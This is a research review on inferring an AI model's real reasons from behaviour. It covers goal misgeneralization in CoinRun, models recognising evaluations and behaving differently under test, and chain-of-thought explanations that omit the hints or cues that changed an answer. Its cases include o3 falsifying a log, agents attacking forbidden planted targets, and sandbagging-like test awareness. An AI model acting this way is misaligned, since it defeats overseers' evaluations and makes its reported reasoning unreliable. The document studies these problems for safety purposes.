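The best-known example of a goal that matched the intended one only in training comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The coin was the only source of reward. A computer generated the levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a few routes.

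After training, the agent competently reached the end of the level and collected the coin. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and went to the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin.

"Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every training level, so more levels of that kind would never have shown which goal the agent was pursuing. A third goal, reaching the wall, was also consistent with its behaviour. The researchers needed further experiments to find that moving right explained the behaviour better.

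Scores can mislead even in tests where the two goals require different behaviour. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way collected the coin in 59% of levels where the coin was no longer always at the end, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.5%. The 59% is therefore weak evidence that the trained agent had even partly learned to seek coins, because the small difference could have come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, examined a CoinRun agent's internal state, and their results suggest that it did not represent the coin at all.

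Langosco and colleagues found a similar ambiguity between colour and shape. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of the trials they counted. Its training was consistent with following either the colour or the shape.

These agents were small networks that had no idea of being tested, so different reasons can produce the same behaviour without anything like deception.

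### Models that recognise tests

A language model can also recognise that it is being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) studies how often models reason about being graded, rewarded or monitored, which it calls metagaming. While OpenAI was training its o3 model to be more capable, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI had not trained it on tests of that kind. Earlier work had found that this awareness affected how often o3 misbehaved.

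One of their results closely resembles the hotel's problem. A test gave o3 a strong incentive to falsify a log. Late in capabilities training, o3 misbehaved in 95.2% of runs and reasoned about grading or oversight in 54.9%. In the released version, those figures were 0.7% and 2.7%. The OpenAI researchers write that o3 may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or may have learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight. They were still working on a way to tell which.

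Six months later, OpenAI reported a similar uncertainty about Astra. In one test, the company gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target in the surrounding system, which they had no permission to attack. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made substantial attacks on the planted target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the set-up is easy to recognise and that Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half of the runs. OpenAI says this reasoning seems to have been largely about whether the exercise was deliberately impossible, which is different from recognising the planted target as a trap. A zero attack rate is possible whether or not Astra recognised the trap.

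Apollo Research, an outside group that also tested Astra, found that the model wrote about being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Apollo had only three days for its tests. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about whether Astra was aligned.

Bad behaviour can also be harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute saw Astra attack forbidden targets in simulated exercises, often after considering that its surroundings might be fake. If Astra attacks only when it correctly judges that a target is simulated, the attacks are weaker evidence of what it would do to a real one. The institute was still investigating this.

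All these figures cover only what models write. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model, reports that the model wrote about being evaluated significantly more often than its predecessors. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes rates of evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading as "significant, and not always verbalized", so a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

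In the replayed coding tasks, Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI left out every task where either model had shown this awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags at level 3. This makes it less likely that Astra's improvement came entirely from recognising tests, although the comparison can't rule out that the models recognised some tests without writing it down.

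### Objections

One objection is that this problem affects all reasoning from experience. Philosophers of science have long pointed out that any finite set of observations fits many theories, yet people still manage to trust one another. A hotel, for example, hires a cashier after an interview and a few references, without proof of the cashier's motives.

The objection is right that nobody can demand certainty about an AI model's reasons, but it is less convincing as an argument for trusting models as people trust each other. Employers know a good deal about how people behave in general, hear about a cashier's conduct from people the cashier was not trying to impress, and count the till without warning. Overseers have less experience with AI models, and developers keep replacing the models that overseers know. Santos-Grueiro adds that statistical inference usually assumes that the thing measured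 does not respond to the measurement. That assumption may fail for a model, which may behave differently when it is being tested.

Knowing how a model was trained challenges the argument more seriously. Most of the million policies that fit the engineer's record are absurd. Nobody expects training to produce an agent that is dishonest only on the third, eighth and seventeenth untested tasks. If the steady agent was a thousand times as likely as the conditional one before the tests, it is still a thousand times as likely after them, and the engineer could reasonably rely on those odds.

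Those odds are hard to know. CoinRun's designers rewarded only the coin, so it was natural to guess that the agent would learn to seek coins. Langosco and colleagues suggest that training tends to favour a substitute goal when its features are simpler or it gives more frequent feedback. Generally preferring simple explanations would not have helped here, because "go right" is at least as simple as "get the coin".

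Santos-Grueiro replies to this objection with an experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. The researcher trained it on about 1,500 examples to print one label when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated, and another when told it was in real use. It then chose the right label for every new prompt. But when the researcher reworded those statements, it was right in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. Two-thirds of its answers contained no valid label, and all but one of the rest had the label for evaluations.

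The experiment shows that a model can easily learn to behave differently when it sees a sign of testing. It is weak evidence of how likely this is in ordinary training, because Santos-Grueiro taught the behaviour directly. The o3 results are better evidence, since reasoning about grading increased without anyone trying to teach it. The OpenAI researchers point out that a model could get through alignment training by working out what the graders reward, without adopting the intended motives. Knowing how a model was trained can therefore also make a worrying hypothesis more likely. When this knowledge favours the good hypothesis, the overseer is relying on evidence other than the model's results, so premise 2 still holds.

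The most practical objection is that more varied tests would leave fewer possible reasons for a behaviour, and experiments with CoinRun support it. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent could then reach coins placed anywhere. Variety also helps in testing, where one level with the coin in the middle can reveal more about what the agent is pursuing than thousands with the coin at the end.

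But variety helps only if it separates the intended reason from its rival. The original CoinRun levels varied a great deal, but the coin's position stayed the same. A small amount of the right variety may not be enough. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, the agent still used the top right corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area. Researchers also have to suspect a rival reason before they can design a test for it, and counterfactual experiments have the same difficulty.

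A developer can partly avoid this by taking tests from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company removes an old model's reply from a real conversation and has a new model write another. Nobody has to guess which features matter. The tests are also hard to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and nearly 100% of traditional tests. By Santos-Grueiro's bound, a model that can barely tell tests from real use can treat them only slightly differently.

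This method addresses much of the worry about common behaviour. Its predictions of how often a model would misbehave were typically off by a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were about ten times larger. But OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. People may also use a more capable model for tasks that don't appear in any past conversation. If nobody has let an agent work alone on payment code, there are no records to replay.

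### Testing whether a disposition is stable

Another approach is to test how firmly a model holds to its good behaviour. In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) proposes such a test based on Aristotle's distinction between people who do right against their inclinations and people whose inclinations agree with what is right. Both can act identically, but Zare expects the two dispositions to respond differently to pressure.

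The tester would alter the activity inside a model's network, keep it altered for some time, then stop. They would then check whether the model returns to appropriate behaviour in comparable situations without the original prompt or any cue about reward. A single brief alteration would prove nothing, because any system drifts back once the alteration ends.

The tester would also need a comparison model that behaves the same way in ordinary tests, but whose behaviour has a different cause. It might be following instructions in its prompt, or its developers might have trained it on the signs of a test rather than on the underlying reasons. If both models recover in the same way, the method has failed to tell them apart.

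Zare presents this as a research programme and reports no results. Zare also accepts that talk of settling back into a disposition is mostly metaphorical for models that carry no memory from one step to the next.

Even a clear recovery would show only that a disposition is durable, and Zare notes that a vicious disposition can be at least as durable as a virtuous one. The conditional agent works carefully whenever tests are present, and that habit might survive any amount of disturbance. The engineer would still have to give the agent a fault with no tests present to discover that the habit depends on them.

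## When a model's stated explanation is not what moved it

The hotel's engineer has so far judged the agent by its patches. To find out why the agent made them, the engineer could ask it. The agent might reply with a rationale, the reasons a model states for its answer, such as that it found a faulty leap-year rule and corrected it. The engineer could also read the agent's chain of thought. Either would be a very easy reason check if it were accurate, but models often leave out what changed their answer.

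### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the reasoning that produced the output. People easily confuse the two, but an explanation can be one without being the other. Suppose a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and a judge reads its explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge would take it for the program's real reasoning.

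They argue that people cannot measure faithfulness by rating explanations. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The ratings therefore measure how plausible the explanations seem.

Testing whether explanations lead people to better decisions does not show whether those explanations reflect the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights the words it supposedly relied on. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. People would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the program's reasoning.

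Any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that nobody will find a perfectly faithful one. They recommend asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs.

### Explanations that people give

Psychologists found a similar problem in people. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right, and 12% chose the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

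Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. On this view, someone who explains a choice often infers a likely cause, much as an onlooker would. Petter Johansson and colleagues later asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographs of faces, then sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Most people did not notice, and many gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

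A review ten years after the 1977 paper objected that its idea of a mental process was unclear and that decisive tests of introspection are hard to design. Wilson conceded in 2002 that the original claims had gone too far. A more specific objection is that shoppers in the stockings experiment may have looked from left to right and kept the latest pair unless it seemed worse. Position would then have mattered only because it set the order of comparison. A shopper who said "this pair seemed at least as good as the others" would have described the comparison truthfully without mentioning position.

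*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a close parallel in a language model. Researchers at Anthropic traced the activity in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Part of the network did something like looking up the rough sum of a number near 36 and a number near 60, while other parts worked on the addition more precisely. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits column by column and carrying the one. That explanation is plausible because most people would do the sum that way on paper.

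### Planting a hint

Tracing a network in this way takes a lot of work for each example. Most studies instead plant a reason themselves and see whether the model reports it. The usual experiment has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that favours a different option, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to C.
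4. Count how many of the chains of thought in those cases mention the hint.

The first three steps are a counterfactual test, and the fourth checks whether the model reported the influence that the test found.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, put 498 questions to 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model saw each question with the professor hint once, for a total of 5,976 runs. In 2,034 of them (34%), the model switched to the professor's option, which was always wrong. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint as a reason in 1,097 of those 2,034 runs, an acknowledgement rate of 53.9%. The rate leaves out the other 3,942 runs because the hint did not change the model's answer, so there was no influence to report.

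Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of experiment in 2023. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 a set of examples in which the correct option always had the same letter. On new questions, the models often chose that letter and argued for it in detail without mentioning the pattern. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on one set of tasks. An online essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, describes the experiment as a test of a simple picture in which the question leads to the reasoning, which leads to the answer. The results contradict that picture because the letter pattern changed the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

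In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test two reasoning models, models trained to write long chains of thought. Young reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space does not explain the omissions.

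The 12 models in Young's study, published in March 2026, acknowledged hints more often. They switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged that they acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

These figures do not show that reasoning models became more faithful between 2025 and 2026. Young also tested DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8%, nearly double the Anthropic figure for the same model. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge may have been more lenient about what counted as acknowledging a hint, and the company serving the model may have updated it.

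### What counts as acknowledging a hint

A person or program has to decide whether each chain of thought acknowledges the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. The first searched for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases. The second ran the same search, then asked a panel of three language models about the cases with no match, which raised the figure to 82.6%. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, found an acknowledgement in 69.7%.

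The disagreement was much larger for some hints than for others:

| Hint | Text search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Tags in the prompt list this as the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |

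With the professor hint, the search and panel found an acknowledgement in 883 cases where Claude Sonnet 4 did not, and the reverse happened only twice. The search counts any mention of the professor as an acknowledgement, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the chain of thought relied on the professor's opinion. For example, a model might note that the professor favours C, then give a chemical argument for C that it would not have produced without the hint. The search would count this as faithful, but a stricter judge might not.

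The choice of classifier also changes which models look most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 with the search and panel but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. *Lie to Me* calls the rankings stable across the two classifiers, which is hard to reconcile with these changes in rank.

Young did not have people label the cases, so the comparison cannot show which classifier is right. The best choice depends partly on what the classifier is for. A passing mention is enough to warn an overseer that something improper was in the prompt, but learning the model's reason requires the stricter standard. By that standard, models left out the professor's influence almost half the time.

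### The chain of thought and the final answer

A third study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, March 2026), searched models' chains of thought and final answers separately for words connected with the hint. Of the 10,506 cases in which a model followed a hint, 55.4% had such words only in the chain of thought, 32.4% in both texts, 11.8% in neither, and 0.5% only in the answer.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, used these words in 93% of its chains of thought but in none of its 819 answers. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint in its chain of thought but left it out of its answer in only 19.6% of cases.

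The title suggests that models know about the hint and conceal it, but the evidence for that is weak. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so a short reply could leave out the hint along with everything else. The search words also included "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in a long chain of thought that has nothing to do with the hint. Even so, the paper is probably right that someone who reads only a model's answers will miss many of the acknowledgements in its chain of thought.

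### Contradictory answers without a hint

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models explain themselves accurately when nobody plants artificial hints to mislead them. The researchers asked ordinary questions in both directions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". They removed pairs that were ambiguous or could have the same answer both ways, which left 4,834 pairs with one correct yes and one correct no. Fifteen leading models answered each question ten times.

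Sometimes a model answered yes to both a question and its reverse, or no to both, and gave a reasonable-sounding argument each time. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, it said no in 198 of 200 runs. In the run they print, it reasoned correctly that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. The answer to the reverse question should therefore be yes, but Gemini said no in 126 of 200 runs. In one of them, it argued that places on different continents are not meaningfully south of each other.

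To avoid counting random mistakes, Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model had to lean towards yes or towards no across the group of similar questions. And the question it got wrong more often had to be the one whose correct answer went against that leaning. GPT-4o-mini's answers met these conditions on 13.5% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's on 0.14%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, when it could reason at length, on only two pairs, or 0.04%.

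Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore looks almost perfectly faithful here, although it left out the hint 75% of the time in Anthropic's study. The two figures are compatible because Anthropic counted only cases where a hint had changed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted all pairs of questions, including the great majority in which nothing suggests a hidden influence.

They propose that a question's wording inclines the model towards yes or no, and the model then writes an argument for that answer. They could partly detect this leaning from the network's internal state before the model had written any reasoning. They acknowledge that reversing a question may instead lead the model to recall different facts, in which case each chain of thought could accurately report faulty recall. That would explain why a model gives a film two different release dates, but it is less convincing for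 the Ajay River, where the model had the geography right both times and changed what it took "south" to mean.

### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint experiments do not distinguish an unfaithful explanation from an incomplete one. A network's output depends on a vast number of small calculations, so no short text could report everything that influenced it. A chain of thought that leaves out the professor may still describe the rest of the reasoning correctly, just as the shopper described comparing the stockings but did not mention their order.

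They took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and tested them in other ways, such as replacing the whole text with three dots to see whether the answer changed. In some models, more than half passed at least one of these tests, which means the text had helped to produce the answer even though it did not mention the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava also had each model try the same question many times. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would mention it was close to 90% for one small Google model but stayed below 50% for the other two models. They take the rise as a sign that single attempts leave things out for lack of room. However, a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its attempts would still have about an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 (1 − 0.87¹⁶). An overseer usually has only one chain of thought to read, the one that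 led to the action. When the hint was in the prompt's metadata or took the form of black squares beside the correct options, extra attempts made little difference.

The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful explanations is sound, but it only helps the engineer so much. Suppose everything in the agent's chain of thought is true, including its description of the leap-year rule, but it doesn't mention that the agent took the expected number of nights from a test. The engineer would still be missing the information they wanted.

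Barez and colleagues address this objection in the November 2026 version of their paper by not requiring a chain of thought to describe every internal calculation. They count it as faithful only if its steps affect the answer, the answer depends on the stated reasoning rather than on something else, and the text discloses every critical factor. They add that the steps should be sound. Soundness fits badly with the other conditions, because a model can reason unsoundly and report that reasoning accurately. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this by calling soundness "not a strict requirement", but then describe all four conditions as jointly necessary.

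They also rank failures by what a reader can still learn from the text. If the model took its answer from a hint but presents an argument for it instead, the text is actively misleading. A chain of thought that gives the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct length of 13 without comment, is partly useful, because the answer is right and a careful reader can spot the inconsistency. Text that leaves out a shortcut, such as a memorised sum, is incomplete but not false.

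Researchers often rely on models' explanations. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought, and 21.7% of them made a central claim that depended on the chain of thought revealing how the model worked. The July version, *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025), put the figure at 24.4%. The new version uses a five-level scale and excludes papers that mention interpretability only in passing, so the fall does not show that researchers became more careful. The figures for particular fields changed much more between versions. For papers on autonomous systems, the share fell from 17 of 27 to 14 of 37.

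### When a model needs to write its reasoning down

The fullest reply to the hint experiments is *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Like Korbak and colleagues, METR treats the chain of thought as a model's working memory, not as its account of itself. A model can use a hint like "the answer is C" without writing anything down, so it is unsurprising when the chain of thought doesn't mention the hint. To plan an act of sabotage, the model would probably have to write down some of the steps.

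To test this, METR first dealt with a flaw in the earlier experiments, where a model may switch answers by luck. It ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 multiple-choice questions without any hints. Of the 52 questions the model got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. METR therefore used hard mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and kept only those a model had failed in all ten attempts. If the model solved one of these after seeing a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue.

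METR wrote 131 clues. Some stated the answer outright, while others took work to decipher, such as one that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too hard for the model to use without writing something down. METR found only three of these runs in which the model might have neither shown its working nor mentioned the clue.

This result depends on a relaxed standard of faithfulness. METR gives the example of a clue that reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". A model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The relaxed standard counts this as faithful because all the steps are there, even though the story about the dream is untrue. When METR checked only whether models mentioned the clue, the models did so unreliably, even with complex clues. The experiment is therefore good evidence that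 an overseer can learn what a model did from its chain of thought, but not that the overseer can believe the reasons the model gives.

For many purposes, finding out what the model did is enough. METR had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the problem and the chain of thought without seeing the clue, and judge whether the first model had used it. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that did not. It did about as well when the clue was trivial and the first model did not need to write about it. Even when the first model left out the clue, it could not give a convincing solution to a problem it was unable to solve.

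A false-alarm rate of 3.8% on honest runs can still be a serious problem when misconduct is rare. If one run in 1,000 used a clue, 100,000 runs would produce about 99 correct alarms and 3,800 false ones, so only about one alarm in 39 would be correct. The test was also easier than real monitoring in some ways. METR had to press the models hard to use the clues at all, and the honest runs had different prompts. METR also accepts that simple influences may leave no trace in the text, for example when a protected characteristic such as race affects how a model reviews a CV.

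In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (September 2026), Jia and Mu tested more directly whether models depend more on their written reasoning when a task is hard. They took problems that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its chain of thought, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. The model could ignore the altered step, notice the mistake and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer.

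Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, followed the altered step to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, where its normal accuracy was 86.5%. The rate was 22.3% on general knowledge, where its normal accuracy was 74.8%, and 40.9% on harder reasoning tasks, where it was 57.9%. The alterations could explain part of this difference, since Jia and Mu changed numbers in the mathematics and wording elsewhere. But within the general-knowledge test, which used the same kinds of alteration throughout, the rate still ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for a subject called global facts.

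Two people who checked a random sample found a smaller difference, with 0% for mathematics, 15% for general knowledge and 24% for the harder tasks. The order was the same, and it also held for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. A small DeepSeek model trained for reasoning was an exception. It seldom followed an altered step, and did so less often on general knowledge than on mathematics, although mathematics was harder for it. None of the models had more than nine billion parameters, so the pattern may differ in the much larger models that most people use.

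These results support METR's assumption that the text matters more when a task is hard for the model, but they do not show that the text is faithful on hard tasks. A model that follows a step altered to be wrong is using the text, but it may have written the original step for reasons it left out. If the model ignores the altered step, the original may still have been accurate, because the model may have done the same calculation internally.

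Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, show how a model can learn to write a step without using it. They trained small networks on sums such as 2 × 9 − 19, with the intermediate step 18 − 19 written out before the answer. To find out whether a network got its answer from the written step or directly from the original sum, the researchers replaced the 18 with another number. The networks relied on the written step when few of the steps in the training data contained errors. Above a certain error rate, they learned to ignore the step but still wrote one. They were less likely to ignore it when the sums were longer, and so harder to do in one go.

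A correct answer does not show whether the reasoning before it was faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) measured how much each step in a chain of thought depended on earlier text that the step's stated logic did not call for. This hidden dependence was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the final answer was right.

The hotel's engineer can learn the most from the agent's explanation when the work takes many steps. If the agent found the faulty leap-year rule in a large program, its chain of thought probably shows the search, and the engineer should be suspicious of a patch if it doesn't. Copying an expected number from a test takes only one step, so the agent might never mention it. Even if the chain of thought contains a convincing repair, the engineer still needs the counterfactual test.

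## Testing an explanation by what it predicts

The hotel's engineer can test what the agent's explanation predicts, even without being able to look up the true cause of a patch. If the agent worked from the leap-year rule, as it claims, changing the expected numbers in a counterfactual test should not change its patch.

Counterfactual simulatability is a substitute for knowing the true cause of a model's behavior. An explanation is good by this standard if it lets an observer predict what the model will do when the input changes.

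### Predicting from an explanation

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to explanations in ordinary language. They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 said yes and explained that people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader of that explanation would expect GPT-4 to give the same answer about pork belly, but it said pork belly was not hard to find.

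One method scores an explanation for precision and generality, using related questions that the explanation implies an answer to. Precision is the share of those questions on which the model gives the implied answer. Generality is one minus the average similarity between the questions, so an explanation that covers more varied cases scores higher. "All birds can fly" is more general than "eagles can fly", but it is less precise if the model answers that penguins can't fly.

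GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's explanations had a precision of about 80% on yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would score 50%. When the researchers made a model argue for an answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can detect a bad explanation. Precision did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations, which suggests that training models to give explanations people like would not make those explanations more precise.

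An observer can often guess a model's next answer without an explanation, so *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the explanation adds. A second language model, the predictor, receives one case and the first model's answer to it, then predicts the first model's answer to a similar case. If the predictor's accuracy is A₀ without the explanation and A₁ with it, the normalised gain is (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀). An improvement from 70% to 79% is a gain of 30%, because it removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error.

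The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, on subjects such as heart disease and income. A model's own explanations also helped more than those other models wrote for the same answer, even when those models were stronger.

However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

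Mayne and colleagues recorded only one answer per case, and a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so some of these reversals could be due to chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness should allow for this. Chance is a less likely explanation in this case, because Claude Opus 4.5 made a similar reversal on the same dilemma. But the case is not typical. In the questions about income, changing a person's education made a misleading explanation more likely, while changing their sex or race made almost no difference.

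### How CHIVE tests a cause

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour that nobody had planned. Their system, CHIVE, first has a model answer thousands of prompts 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from real chatbot conversations. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, then screens the responses for unexpected behaviour that appears in at least 30% of them.

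One of the prompts asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script that contained this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

With max set to 10 and min to 2, the function picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so it returns a number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma treated max as the upper limit and got the range wrong.

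The investigator next runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt and collects new responses, and another model counts how many still show the behaviour. Renaming max and min to a and b leaves the calculation unchanged, but it cut the error from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. Other edits helped to narrow down the cause:

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
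| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% |
| Rename only max, to a | 17% |
| Rename only min, to offset | 7% |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 57% |
| Rename them to range and offset | 20% |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment on what max and min really do | 73% |

Gemma seems to have relied on what the pair of names suggested, even though it often did the arithmetic correctly first. Neither name had much effect on its own, and the surrounding script did not matter.

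Finally, a separate judge, also a language model, scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation. Karvonen and colleagues still don't treat these explanations as the truth, because many are probably partly wrong. They score predictions only against the measured effects of the edits.

They turn each edit into a claim that it would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points, count it as false if the change was at most 15, and discard anything in between. The wide gap is sensible because 30 responses give only a rough estimate. If a behaviour really occurs half the time both before and after an edit, the two measured rates will differ by more than 15 points about a quarter of the time, but they will differ by 50 points or more in fewer than one in a thousand cases.

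CHIVE also found chains of thought that left out an important cause. When Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it always included *Phineas and Ferb*. In its chain of thought, it gave the show's popularity as the reason. The show was first on the list. When the investigator moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also failed to mention position when they explained their choice of stockings.

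### Three tools for reading a model's activations

As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. If these contain information about why the model behaves as it does, a tool that reads them should help someone predict the effect of an edit. Karvonen and colleagues tested three such tools.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used one to recover secret words from models trained to hint at them without stating them.

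A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one copy of a model writes the description and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for making the rebuilt activation match the original.

A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a small number of active features, which researchers label with the concepts that seem to trigger them.

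The predictor read the conversation and a claim about an edit, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could also use one of the tools up to five times. The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor rates a random true claim as more probable than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
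|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools did not help with Qwen3-8B either. Allowing more tool calls made no difference, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings.

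The tools did affect the predictors' answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus was more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect, but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour.

In one conversation, a user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a streamer, and Gemma looked up "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. xqc is a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers. Given those descriptions, the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would not matter. Without the autoencoder, the predictor had correctly identified where the name came from.

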